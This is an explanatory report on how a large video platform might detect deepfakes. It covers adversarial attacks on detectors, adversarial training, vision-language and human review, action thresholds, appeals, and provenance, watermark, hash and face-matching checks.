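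This estimate is calculated, not measured, because Cakiroglu and colleagues attacked single detectors rather than a whole cascade. On a platform with ten million uploads a day, the attacker in the example would need to add 110,000 videos a day, which should be conspicuous. A shorter surge might still delay checks at an important moment, such as the night before an election.

Ordering the queue by expected views and limiting how many places one account can take would both help. Ordering by views would send videos from new accounts with no followers to the back, but a harmful fake can come from a small account. The limit could delay clips from an honest news agency, which may upload hundreds a day.

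### Is optical hardware harder to attack?

Kashani and colleagues expect white-box attacks, which rely on knowing a model's parameters, to be much harder against the optical system than against an ordinary neural network. A thief can copy a stolen ordinary network's parameters exactly, but they argue that copying the optical system would require measuring the fixed delays in its diffractive layers at the finest scale that light can resolve. They consider this nearly impossible in practice.

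#### What UCLA tested

The team simulated ten attackers, each with a different sample of Celeb-DF training videos. The attackers had no access to the encoder or the optics, so each used Xception, a standard image network, as a substitute to work out a single pattern to add to every frame of every video. The pattern changed each pixel by at most one, two, four or eight grey levels.

The researchers tested the optical designs and a fully digital detector on videos with these patterns applied. The design with diffractive layers had 10% to 25% higher specificity than the digital detector and a 5% to 12% lower attack success rate. At eight grey levels, the version with two layers was also more accurate than the one without layers. The team describes bench experiments only for the design without layers, so these results probably come from simulations.

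The advantage seems to come almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The researchers equate a lower attack success rate with higher accuracy, and accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity when a test has equal numbers of real and fake videos. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, accuracy rises by 5 points and specificity by 10, which leaves no gain in sensitivity. Pairing the high ends implies a loss of about one point in sensitivity. Fewer false alarms would help keep the second stage from being flooded, but the figures don't suggest that the layers stop more fakes.

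The test also shows little about the value of hidden optics. The attackers didn't know the digital detector's parameters either, so something else must explain the difference. The layers may have improved the classifier, or the threshold may have suited one system more than the other, as it seems to have done in the team's tests of harder face swaps.

#### Objections to the secrecy argument

Even complete success in this test would show resistance only to transfer attacks. An attacker who can see the system's verdicts may not need to know its design, because a query attack uses only the videos submitted and the verdicts returned. The optical system chooses frames at random, but any resulting inconsistency in its verdicts would probably do little to confuse an attacker, because it flagged the fakes in its main test almost every time across 100 random selections.

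The encoder is another weakness because it is ordinary software that someone could steal. In the basic design, only lenses and empty space follow the encoder, so an attacker would have no complicated pattern to measure.

A thief may not have to measure the diffractive layers either, because the researchers design them on a computer and a file with the exact delays must exist. If simulations of the layers match the hardware as closely as simulations of the basic design did, a leaked file would give an attacker a close simulated copy.

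A rough copy might also be enough for an attacker. The basic design tolerates slightly misaligned parts, which suggests that a copy with similar errors could still behave much like the original. Errors in the fine pattern on a diffractive layer may matter more, and the paper reports no test of how closely an attacker would have to reproduce that pattern.

Security engineers have long distrusted designs that depend on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it, as long as the key stays secret. Users can change a leaked key, but an operator would have to make a new etched layer to replace a leaked one. Several interchangeable sets of layers would work more like keys, but someone would have to show that an attack on one set fails on the others.

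Secrecy can still make an attack slower and harder. But a platform can also keep a digital detector secret, so the optical version has a clear advantage only if someone steals the system. Optics & Photonics News overstates the evidence when it describes the processor as inherently resilient to attacks.

#### What test would settle it?

A fair test would compare a physical system with diffractive layers against a digital detector that is equally accurate on unaltered video. Both would use thresholds that flag the same share of real videos.

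In a test, some attackers would see only the verdicts and get the same number of tries against each system. Others would have the encoder and the full optical design. The researchers could add errors to the attackers' copy of the design to measure how accurate a stolen copy must be for attacks to work. They would need to report missed fakes and false alarms separately.

If attackers who see only the verdicts succeeded equally often against both systems, hiding the optics would add no protection against outsiders. The difficulty of measuring the optics precisely would protect against theft if attackers with the full design succeeded but those with slightly inaccurate copies failed, as long as the design file stayed secret.

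### Training on attacked examples

Tau-Anchor is the best evidence that a defence can work on video. It starts with a large image network already trained on images altered to fool it. It then trains the network further on fakes altered to score as more real and real clips altered to score as more fake. This training also pushes the scores of altered fakes near the threshold further above it, because those are the fakes the detector would miss first.

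The attack training didn't make Tau-Anchor worse on unaltered video. A version trained without attacks had a slightly lower AUC on *CivicBench*, 0.914 compared with 0.941. Among the fakes that both versions originally flagged, attacks of four grey levels got 33% past this version and 15% past Tau-Anchor.

Tau-Anchor's protection weakens as the attacker's changes get larger. On AIGVDBench, the general collection it trained on, it caught 94% of fakes with no attack, 88% with changes of four grey levels and 47% with changes of eight. The protection is also weaker on unfamiliar video. On a collection with clips from recent generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, a version of Tau-Anchor trained on GenVidBench caught 38% of fakes with no attack and 23% with changes of four grey levels. An ordinary image network caught 42% with no attack, but none with changes of one grey level.

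A large platform could handle the extra computing. Tau-Anchor's network has roughly 630 million parameters. It uses about 8 trillion operations to process 11 frames, compared with 5 trillion for TwinD's 32 frames. At TwinD's speed, about six A100 chips could run the network on ten million clips a day. But the 11 frames cover less than two seconds of video in most of the tests, so longer uploads would need more frames or wider gaps between them.

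Serrano and colleagues found the same weakness with unfamiliar images. The table shows the share of attacked images that their detectors misclassified, averaged over all three attacks.

| Attacked examples in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, different design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 69% | 53% | 56% |
| One attack | 20% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
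| Three attacks made with several designs | 5% | 6% | 57% | 57% |

The broadest training lowered AUC on unaltered FaceForensics++ images only from 0.954 to 0.943, and raised it on Celeb-DF. But the training gave no protection against attacks on Celeb-DF images. When it left out one attack, that attack still fooled the detectors on 30% to 40% of FaceForensics++ images.

Even the low figures are optimistic, because the researchers made all the attacked test images using the original detectors. A determined attacker would target the retrained version.

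*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) presents a defence that needs no attacked examples in training and reports a substantial improvement against known attacks. Cakiroglu and colleagues retrained the defence for video and attacked it directly. It caught 23% of fakes without an attack, 2% when the attack could change each pixel by up to one grey level, and none when it could change them by two. The defence was designed for still images, but the result is a warning against relying on tests that use attacks made for another detector.

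### Attack-aware and randomised detectors

*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025) describes a detector trained on images edited in ways that can hide traces of manipulation, such as recompression, slight warping and added grain. For each training image, the program tries three edits and trains on the one that causes the largest error. To check a new image, it scores three slightly different versions and averages their scores.

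At a single threshold, the detector was at least 99% accurate on all six kinds of edit. But the test had only 240 still images and no attacker who adapted to the detector. The AUC was 1.000 even for the unedited images, which suggests the test was easy. Moving the threshold raised accuracy on the hardest edit from 94% to about 99%, so this gain doesn't measure the benefit of the training or the averaging.

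Scoring three versions of a video takes about three times as much neural network computation as scoring one. An operator could reduce the extra computation by scoring three versions only when the first score is near the threshold, but a successful attack may push a fake's score well below that range.

Random changes to the input can make an attack less reliable, because the attacker doesn't know which version the detector will score. Fatima and colleagues cite tests on general image classifiers in which the best random changes blocked about 60% of strong attacks by people with partial knowledge and 90% of strong black-box attacks. These rates may not last, because attackers who expect random changes can allow for them, as the attackers in *CivicBench* allowed for compression.

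An operator can also vary the detector itself, for example by choosing one of several at random for each upload. An attacker would then get inconsistent answers, but the operator would have to maintain and calibrate every model. The benefit depends on the detectors having different weaknesses. In Serrano and colleagues' strongest attack, changes made to fool one design also fooled other designs on 90% of FaceForensics++ images, so choosing among similar networks trained on the same data might help very little.

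### Second stages that use different evidence

A second stage can help against framing if it doesn't rely on the same traces as the filter. It might examine the soundtrack, compare the clip with other copies or check where the file came from. Suppose an attacker makes the filter flag 11,000 real videos as fake. If the second stage wrongly flags its usual 1% of them, 110 false flags remain, but if the attack also fools the second stage 90% of the time, 9,900 remain.

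Using different evidence in the second stage makes the final verdict more reliable, but that stage still spends time on real videos framed as fake, and it never receives the fakes that evade the filter. To catch those, the operator needs a second fast filter that runs on every upload, and must escalate any video that either filter flags. An attacker would then have to evade both. The second filter would add computing and false alarms, and it would also make framing easier, because an attacker would need to get a real video flagged by only one of the two.

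### Limiting what attackers can learn

A platform can make query attacks harder by hiding scores, limiting uploads from new accounts and watching for many slightly different copies of one clip. Random delays before removal would also make it harder for attackers to tell which change led to a verdict.

None of the tests described here measures how much these limits help. The query attack in *CivicBench* used up to 1,000 tries per clip at each size of change. At ten uploads a day, 1,000 tries would take one account 100 days, but 100 accounts could make them in a day. Looking for near-copies might therefore work better than limiting each account, though it would also catch people who honestly repost or re-edit a popular clip.

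Delaying removals has a more serious drawback, because harmful fakes stay online longer. An operator could remove the most dangerous videos at once and delay only the less urgent removals, but an attacker would then quickly learn whether the filter catches the most dangerous fakes. Hiding scores affects ordinary users less, although someone whose real video is wrongly removed has less information for an appeal.

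These limits can't stop transfer attacks, which don't require any results from the platform. The limits also fail if the platform uses a commercial detector that anyone can buy, because an attacker can then test videos on the same product in private.

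## What should happen to a video once it is flagged?

Kashani and colleagues' filter wrongly flagged 4.28% of real videos in its main test. On a platform with ten million uploads a day, nearly all of them real, that rate would produce about 428,000 false flags a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 35,700 hours, a full day's work for some 4,500 people. The second check therefore has to be automatic, and human review can only be the third step.

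If the automatic check cleared 99% of those false flags, about 4,300 real videos a day would reach reviewers, and 45 people could handle them. But if 1% of uploads were fake, nearly 99,000 correctly flagged videos would also reach them each day, and the platform would need about 1,000 more reviewers. So it can't have a person review every remaining flag either, and has to save reviewers for the videos where a mistake would do the most harm.

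### Vision-language models

Current vision-language models fall far short of clearing 99% of false flags when the fakes come from unfamiliar generators. Zou and colleagues tested their five-model system on 1,920 such fakes and 5,716 real videos. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from their published scores. The last column shows how much a flag multiplies the odds that a video is fake.

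| System | Fakes caught | Real videos wrongly flagged | F1 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFCU, a small detector | 33% | 5% | 45.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single large model | 75% | 48% | 47.5 | 1.6 |
| Five models, final model reads the reports only | 65% | 30% | 51.0 | 2.2 |
| Five models, final model also sees the video | 82% | 42% | 53.3 | 1.9 |

The five-model system has the best F1, but that was on a test set where a quarter of the videos were fake. Fakes are much rarer on a real platform, so its flags would be much less reliable there. When 1% of uploads are fake, about 19% of the filter's flags are correct. If the second check's errors were independent of the filter's, the five-model system would raise that to only 31%, and reviewers would still receive about 180,000 real videos a day. TFCU would raise it to 62%, but it would miss two-thirds of the fakes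 the filter had caught.

If the final model can see the video, an operator could probably also keep only the texture specialist, drop the other three, and lose almost nothing. In a test before the last stage of training, the final model scored an F1 of 50.5 with the video and all four reports, and 50.4 with the video and only the texture report. Without the video, the four reports together beat the best single report by 2.4 points.

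The written explanations may be more useful to a platform than the extra accuracy, because a reviewer can use them to decide what to check first. In one example, GPT-4o and another large model classified a fake outdoor clip as real because the face looked stable and the light looked natural. The five-model system flagged it, mainly because the person's gaze and expression barely changed while the leaves and background moved, which a reviewer can check in a few seconds.

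But a convincing explanation doesn't make the verdict right. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a language model, wrote the training explanations by merging the comments of five other models, and it was given the correct answer. When all five had misjudged a video, DeepSeek worked backwards from that answer. The detector learned from these explanations to justify its verdicts, and it can presumably justify a wrong one too. DeepSeek was also one of two language models that later graded the explanations. The highest average it gave was 6.37 out of 10, to a version of the five-model system.

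### Crowds of paid workers

The crowd study in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, published in May 2026, used 48 videos from each of two collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC). A quarter of the videos were authentic, and the rest were split equally among those with altered sound, an altered picture or both. Workers from the recruitment site Prolific, nearly all living in the United States, judged four videos each. Every video received ten judgments, for a total of 960.

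The table compares the majority vote with Dempster–Shafer aggregation, which here gives more weight to workers who did well on their other videos.

| Collection and method | Fakes caught, of 36 | Authentic videos flagged, of 12 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M, majority vote | 10 | 1 | 44% |
| AV-Deepfake1M, Dempster–Shafer | 13 | 3 | 46% |
| TMC, majority vote | 20 | 1 | 65% |
| TMC, Dempster–Shafer | 24 | 2 | 71% |

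Neither difference in accuracy between the methods is statistically significant. Each collection has only 12 authentic videos, so wrongly flagging one more of them raises the false-positive rate by about eight percentage points.

Majority voting corrects mistakes that only a minority of workers make, but it amplifies those that most workers make. Individual workers wrongly flagged authentic videos 22.5% of the time, while the majority did so for only one in 12. But on AV-Deepfake1M, workers passed fakes as authentic in 55% of judgments, so the majority missed 72% of the fakes, and more votes wouldn't have helped. Part of the problem may be the task itself. The AV-Deepfake1M clips typically last seven seconds, compared with almost a minute for TMC, and the opening instructions didn't tell workers to keep the sound on.

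The researchers propose that a crowd screen the videos first, and that experts or people using model-assisted tools then verify them and work out what the maker changed. Crowds are bad at identifying what was changed. When workers recognised that a TMC video with altered sound was fake, they blamed the picture alone 72% of the time and the sound alone 1% of the time. They were better at identifying when the alteration occurred. For the typical TMC fake, three-quarters of their timestamps fell close together, so an expert would know which part to examine first. The researchers also suggest sending videos on which the crowd disagrees to further review.

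If a crowd's majority vote could clear videos that an automatic filter had flagged, it would release between 44% and 72% of the fakes the filter had caught. It would be safer to use the vote only to move videos up the queue. A vote of "manipulated" is useful evidence because the majority rarely calls an authentic video manipulated.

Crowds are also not especially cheap. The researchers paid £1.50 for four judgments, so ten judgments of one video would cost £3.75, before any fees to Prolific. At that rate, reviewing 428,000 false flags a day would cost £1.6 million daily. Workers spent about two minutes per judgment on average, including the instructions and a questionnaire, so ten judgments would take about 20 minutes, four times as long as the single review assumed above.

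### Reviewers who can see the detector's verdict

A platform's reviewers will usually know that a detector has flagged the video in front of them, and this could sway them. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, studied this effect in 390 members of the public. Each person judged 32 pictures of faces with the help of one supposed detector and 32 with another. The researchers told participants that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%. In fact, neither detector existed, and half of the verdicts attributed to each were wrong. Some participants had first read two examples of the harm that synthetic images do.

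| Participants | Stated false-positive rate | Followed a "synthetic" verdict | Followed a "real" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not read about harm | 3% | 59% | 67% |
| Had not read about harm | 30% | 53% | 74% |
| Had read about harm | 3% | 57% | 70% |
| Had read about harm | 30% | 63% | 72% |

People followed "real" verdicts more than "synthetic" ones in every row. Zhou and colleagues link this to the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false items make items without warnings seem more credible. A platform's filter passes every fake it fails to recognise, so the platform shouldn't present a pass as a sign that a video is real.

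Participants who had read about harm were more willing to follow the detector with the higher false-alarm rate when it classified an image as synthetic. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who feel at risk prefer too many warnings to too few, but their questionnaire found no difference in perceived risk between the two groups, which weakens this explanation.

These were untrained people looking at still faces, and trained reviewers may behave differently. Work by Matthew Groh and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, suggests a similar danger. Combining human and model judgments improved performance overall, but wrong model predictions pushed people towards wrong answers. An easy precaution is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the score.

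Rushing reviewers may also make them less accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, participants took a median of 34 seconds to judge an item. They correctly identified whether AI had made the item 48% of the time when they answered faster than that, and 56% when they took longer. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and people who take longer may simply be more careful. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt plans that give each reviewer a minute per video.

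### Forensic experts

WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, the network behind the Georgian protest case, began work in March 2023. Its cases come from journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights defenders who already suspect a file or need to show that one is genuine. According to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, the Force takes some of the most difficult cases, and its members use their own judgment. Teams of outside specialists run their detectors on the file and often do other tests. WITNESS then explains the findings in plain language to the person who asked, including what the tools can't establish.

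WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, a brief on how to evaluate detection tools, describes the Force's first two years of cases. Audio made up 64% of the files, video 31% and images 5%. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools failed or gave unreliable results. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing related accounts. One such case was a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier who seemed to be giving a Nazi salute. The detectors contradicted each other, and the analysts had to resolve the case manually. The brief gives no total number of cases or turnaround time, so the Force's capacity is hard to judge.

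Wojciak and anlen describe a team that tested a leaked recording of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure by making its own AI clone of his voice and comparing the two. In other cases, experts who didn't know the local language had to rely on the tools alone and couldn't spot the tools' mistakes. A human-rights group once submitted footage so graphic that some experts chose not to watch it. Several tools happened to agree on that file, but a platform should expect many such videos and decide in advance who, if anyone, has to look at them.

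Some files can't be assessed. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that experts declined certain cases because the quality was too low. Detectors produced no useful result on a poor-quality clip that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine. A platform therefore needs "inconclusive" as a possible outcome, as forensic examiners have, and a rule for what happens next.

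India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit offers the same kind of analysis. The Philippine fact-checkers at VERA Files sent it a clip that appeared to show a dam collapse causing the Nepal–Tibet floods of August 2026. Analysing this one clip took a lot of work. The unit ran five detection tools and examined it by hand before concluding that AI had generated it, according to VERA Files' *Water dam collapse did not cause Nepal-Tibet flood*.

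WITNESS has tried to bring the experts closer to where the fakes circulate. It launched a regional Force in Brazil in September 2026, before the October election, according to its *Reality Check*. Earlier that year, the Brazilian fact-checkers Aos Fatos found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters talking about two presidential candidates. The videos already had millions of views.

TrueMedia, now at Georgetown University, combines automated detectors with human review. A user submits a file or a link to a post, several detectors score it, and an in-house forensics team checks the result. The user receives the combined score, each detector's output, the level of uncertainty and the team's notes, according to TrueMedia's *How It Works*. The service is in closed beta and handles images and audio, with video still to come. A person checks every decision a model makes, according to TrueMedia's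 *Tools*.

That policy is sensible for a public service, but it means the number of cases the service can handle depends on the number of staff. Even running the detectors can be too expensive. TrueMedia's founder, Oren Etzioni, told GeekWire that the high cost of maintaining the original service contributed to its closure in January 2025.

### Why a screening score isn't evidence

An operator sets a filter's threshold to over-flag, so a flag isn't a finding that the video is fake. The probability that a flagged video is fake also depends on where it came from. A flag from Kashani and colleagues' filter multiplies the odds that a video is fake by about 23. For a random upload on a platform where one video in 1,000 is fake, the flag raises the probability to about 2%. For a clip that a fact-checker already considers equally likely to be fake or real, the same flag raises it to 96%, provided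 that the fact-checker's doubts and the filter don't depend on the same clue. A newspaper that reports only that the detector flagged a video leaves out the most important number, the probability that the video is fake.

A score alone also doesn't show why a video was flagged, so nobody can check or dispute it. In the Georgian case, the experts could explain the flag only by looking at the picture themselves. Even professional fact-checkers frequently find confidence scores hard to interpret, according to anlen and Wojciak in *TRIED*. They want to know which moment and which part of the frame looks altered, and what kinds of file the tool can handle.

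### Matching the action to the certainty

Actions that would do more damage to a real video should require stronger evidence. The table shows one possible way to apply this.

| Action | Enough to justify it | Harm if the video is real |
|---|---|---|
| Queue it for a second check | A flag from the filter | A little wasted computing |
| Slow its spread | A flag on a video that is gaining views quickly | News reaches people late |
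| Label it as AI-made | A second check that uses different evidence, plus a reviewer for news and politics | Viewers doubt true footage |
| Remove it | A reviewer who confirms that it breaks a rule | Speech or evidence disappears |
| Report it to the public or the police | A forensic examination | A false accusation |

To set a threshold for each action, let p be the probability that the video is fake, L the harm of leaving a fake alone and W the harm of acting against a real video. The platform should act when

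p × L > (1 − p) × W

If slowing the spread of a real video does a tenth as much harm as letting a fake spread, slowing a flagged video is worthwhile when p, the probability that it is fake, is above 9%. If removing a real video does nine times as much harm as leaving a fake up, removal is worthwhile only when p is above 90%.

In the earlier million-video example, 19% of the filter's flags were correct when 1% of uploads were fake, but only 2.3% were correct when 0.1% were fake. Only the 19% is high enough to justify slowing a video on these figures. After a second check with independent errors, 96% and 70% of the remaining flags were correct, so the platform could remove videos automatically only when 1% of uploads were fake. If the second check repeated as many of the filter's false alarms as it could, those shares would fall to 50% and 9%, and automatic removal would fail the test in both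 cases. Few platforms know their prevalence or the overlap between their checks well enough to know that automatic removal would pass, which is a good argument for having a person review videos before they are removed.

The harm ratios are invented, and the right ones differ from video to video. Slowing the spread of a real cat video for an hour hurts nobody, but slowing a real video of police firing on a crowd could do great harm, and so could letting a fake one spread. If the second check is automatic and takes a few seconds, the platform can hold the upload until it finishes. The delay becomes serious only for videos that wait for a human reviewer.

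A platform shouldn't remove a video just because it is certain the video is fake, since many fakes break no rule. But if the person shown in an intimate video complains, the platform should remove it without waiting to learn whether AI made it.

### When people doubt real footage

After the Nepal floods, which killed more than 1,300 people, fact-checkers found AI-generated videos, recycled clips from other disasters and authentic footage that people had mistaken for AI. Some posts implied that the whole disaster was staged, although satellite images, seismic data and verified videos documented it, according to Full Fact's *No, the Nepal flash flood was not a hoax*. If a platform wrongly labelled a genuine clip as AI, people who deny the disaster could cite that label as evidence that all of it was staged.

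People also have reasons to disown real footage of themselves. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic but found it hard to supply evidence. anlen and Wojciak explain that it is inherently harder to show that a video wasn't manipulated than to find manipulation. One clear trace of editing is enough to show manipulation, but an examiner who finds no trace may have missed one. Disproving a false label can therefore take days, even if applying it took only a second.

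A filter may also wrongly flag some people's videos more often than others'. WITNESS reports that when the Force examined a video of a former president of Ghana, its experts noted that heavy compression combined with darker skin could cause detection tools to give inaccurate results. Footage from conflicts and protests has often been compressed several times before it reaches a platform, and the people who filmed it may have no one who can vouch for it.

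Missed fakes can still do serious harm. The videos of invented voters in Brazil reached millions of people, and a fake intimate video can ruin someone's life with a few dozen views. But a platform that misses a fake can still act on it later. After a wrong removal, the uploader may not have another copy, and it may be too late for the footage to matter.

### Appeals and records

An appeal should involve new evidence and a different reviewer, because running the same detector on the same file will usually produce the same mistake. The uploader may still have the original recording, which is more useful than the compressed copy. Other clips of the same event also help. The platform can explain which part of the video looked wrong but withhold the score to limit what an attacker could learn.

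Most appeals would probably come from people who did post fakes. In the ten-million-video example with 1% fakes and a 99% accurate second check, a platform that acted on every remaining flag would act against about 99,000 fakes and 4,200 real videos a day. If one uploader in ten appealed in each group, the platform would receive about 10,300 appeals a day, only about 420 of them about real videos. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would occupy around 215 people.

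Meta also has an independent Oversight Board that reviews its moderation decisions. In May 2026, WITNESS sent the Board a comment on a case about an AI-generated video of a prominent Hungarian politician, posted shortly before an election. A board can settle questions of principle through such cases, but it couldn't hear thousands of disputes a day.

Appeals by uploaders correct only false alarms. A person shown in a fake that the filter missed also needs a way to complain, and that complaint should send the video straight to the second stage, whatever its score.

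To learn from any of this, a platform has to keep records of the videos it passed as well as those it flagged. A useful record would include:

- a fingerprint of the file and the time of upload
- the version of each detector, its threshold and its score
- the reviewer's judgment before and after seeing the score
- the action, the reason for it and the result of any appeal

Keeping a one-kilobyte record for each of ten million daily uploads would take up only about 10 gigabytes a day. Storing the videos themselves would cost far more and raise privacy problems, so a platform might keep only the videos it removed and a random sample of the rest.

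Recording the detector's version matters because an update can change the score of the same file. Without that record, nobody can reconstruct why the platform removed a video. anlen and Wojciak ask developers whether they have a structured way to review false positives and false negatives over time, and who is responsible for a tool from deployment to retirement. WITNESS also recommends rerunning updated tools on cases that experts have already settled.

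Operators should be careful about using reviewers' decisions as training data. If reviewers tend to agree with the detector's score, a detector trained on their decisions will learn to repeat its own mistakes. The judgments reviewers record before they see the score are safer to train on, and the cases in which they change their minds after seeing it show how much it influences them.

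## Which other first-line checks do platforms use, and what does the law require?

Besides using a detector to judge whether an upload looks forged, a platform can read a signed record of how the file was made, look for an invisible watermark, compare the file with known abusive ones, or search it for the faces of people who have enrolled for protection. These checks can be more reliable than a detector, but each works only if someone has already signed or watermarked the file, reported a copy, or enrolled a face.

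The US, Indian and EU rules described below mostly require labels or quick responses to complaints. Only India's come close to requiring a check of every upload.

### Signed provenance records

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. The standard, now at version 2.4, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains that a generator or editing program records its name, the time and whether AI made or changed the content. The program then signs this record and embeds it in the file, which makes later tampering detectable. The standard covers MP4 files and live video.

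A platform that looks for a record finds an intact one whose signer is on C2PA's trust list, an intact one whose signer may not be on the list, or no record.

False alarms should be rare, because an ordinary video can't contain a valid signature by accident. But a valid record can still mislead, because validation checks only whether the record is well formed and unaltered, not whether the information in it is true (C2PA, 2025). For example, someone could use a camera that signs its recordings to film a deepfake playing on a screen, and the resulting video would have a valid signature.

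The bigger weakness is coverage. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025, and by mid-May 2026 only 54 products from 31 companies had passed, though other products use the standard without certification. Records are also easy to lose, since taking a screenshot or exporting the file through software that drops metadata removes them.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to add the pattern to a finished picture and another to find it.

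In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of everyday change, such as compression, rotation and added text, and set each system's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. The table shows the share of watermarked images that each system still recognised.

| System | Changes of random strength | Changes at full strength |
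|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| WAM | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% |

At these rates, detecting a SynthID-O watermark multiplies the odds that an image carries one by about 1,000, whereas a flag from Kashani and colleagues' optical filter multiplies the odds that a video is fake by only about 23. If 1% of uploads carried the watermark, about 91% of detections would be correct. But with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a platform receiving ten million uploads a day would still mislabel about 10,000 of them, so it would want a stricter threshold for automatic labelling.

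The test used still images, so the rates may differ for video.

Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes adding SynthID to images in May and to audio in July. But many generators add no watermark, and others use their own. In November 2025, TikTok announced a watermark that only TikTok can read. To catch every watermark, a platform would need a decoder for each scheme and each old version, because videos with old watermarks stay in circulation.

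Attackers can remove a watermark by running the picture through another generative model, or forge one to make real footage look AI-made. Gowal and colleagues aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out at scale, which they consider more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the whole model. To counter forgery, they suggest accepting a watermark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint of something the generator produced.

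### Why a missing mark proves nothing

C2PA advises people to treat content with missing credentials cautiously. That may suit an editor checking one file from an unknown source, but a filter built on this advice would flag nearly every real video from an ordinary phone or an old archive. OpenAI is more careful and draws no conclusion about whether an image came from OpenAI if its public verification tool finds neither a credential nor a watermark.

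Suppose 2% of uploads are AI-made, 30% of those arrive with a readable mark, and no real video has one. A video without a mark then has a 1.4% chance of being AI-made, not much lower than the 2% for all uploads. If 90% of AI-made videos arrived with a mark, the chance would fall to 0.2%.

Even the 0.2% would be misleading for the most harmful fakes, because people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks, or strip the marks out. If nearly all harmful deepfakes arrive unmarked, a missing mark is almost no evidence that a video isn't one. A platform needs a classifier for these cases, because it can flag a new, unmarked fake of someone who has never heard of these schemes.

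### Fingerprints of known abusive files

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Services such as StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, use fingerprints to stop the spread of intimate images. The person shown in an image generates its fingerprint on their own device and sends only the fingerprint, so nobody at the service sees the image. Participating platforms then look for uploads with a matching fingerprint.

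The method works equally well for real and AI-made images, so it avoids the problem that a detector can't measure consent. However, it can't catch a file until someone has found and reported it.

How often hash matching raises false alarms depends on the kind of hash. An exact hash almost never matches the wrong file, but re-encoding the video changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash is computed from what the picture looks like, so it can still match after compression or resizing, but it sometimes matches a different picture. Gowal and colleagues point out that false positives from perceptual matching increase as the database grows, because each upload could match more entries by chance.

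People could also submit codes for lawful videos they want to suppress, and a service that never receives the files can't detect this. A platform should therefore have a person look at a matched video before removing it permanently.

### Matching the faces of enrolled people

YouTube's likeness detection scans each new upload once for the faces of people who have signed up. According to YouTube, people must be over 18 to sign up and must provide a government ID and a short video of their face. If the system finds a possible match, the person can review the video and ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube then considers factors such as whether the video is parody.

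A match is weak evidence that a video is fake, because the tool can also bring up genuine footage. But it identifies who appears in the video, which most detectors don't do. The person with the strongest interest in the result reviews each match first, so YouTube doesn't have to hire someone to look at every one.

The number of false matches grows with enrolment. Suppose a million people enrol and YouTube compares one face in each of its 20 million daily uploads with all of them. If the system wrongly matched one pair of faces in a billion, it would produce 20,000 false matches a day, or one per enrolled person about every 50 days. A person could easily review that many. A bigger problem for celebrities would be the thousands of genuine clips that also match their faces.

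YouTube acknowledges that the tool misses some altered videos. As of spring 2026, the tool didn't cover cloned voices, though YouTube planned to add them that year. The age limit also leaves out school pupils, who are common victims of fake intimate images.

YouTube first offered its likeness-detection tool to members of its Partner Programme, then to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists, according to its post *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. In May 2026 it started opening the tool to all adult creators, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that YouTube called the number of removals so far "very small". This could mean that most matches are harmless, that the tool misses many deepfakes, or that few people had enrolled.

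### A sensible order for the checks

A platform could start with the checks that need the least computing and finish with the classifier, which is the least reliable.

| Order | Check | Work per upload | What a positive result means | What the platform could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fingerprint | A short calculation and a search of a list | Someone has reported this file or a similar one | Hold the video and confirm the match |
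| 2 | Signed record | Reading metadata and checking a signature | The signer states that AI made or changed the file | Label it |
| 3 | Watermark | Decoding frames and running a network for each scheme | A participating generator probably made the picture | Label it |
| 4 | Face match | Finding faces and comparing them | An enrolled person may appear | Notify that person |
| 5 | Classifier | Running a detector on several frames | The video resembles known fakes | Send it to the second stage |

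Fingerprints come first because a match can stop an intimate video before anyone sees it. The platform should read the signed record before re-encoding the file, since re-encoding may destroy the record. The last three checks can share the decoded frames, and the face matcher and a face-based classifier can share face crops.

The earlier checks would hardly reduce the classifier's work. If 2% of uploads are AI-made and 30% of those carry a mark, the checks can identify only 0.6% of uploads as AI-made. They are still worth running because their positive results are more trustworthy than the classifier's.

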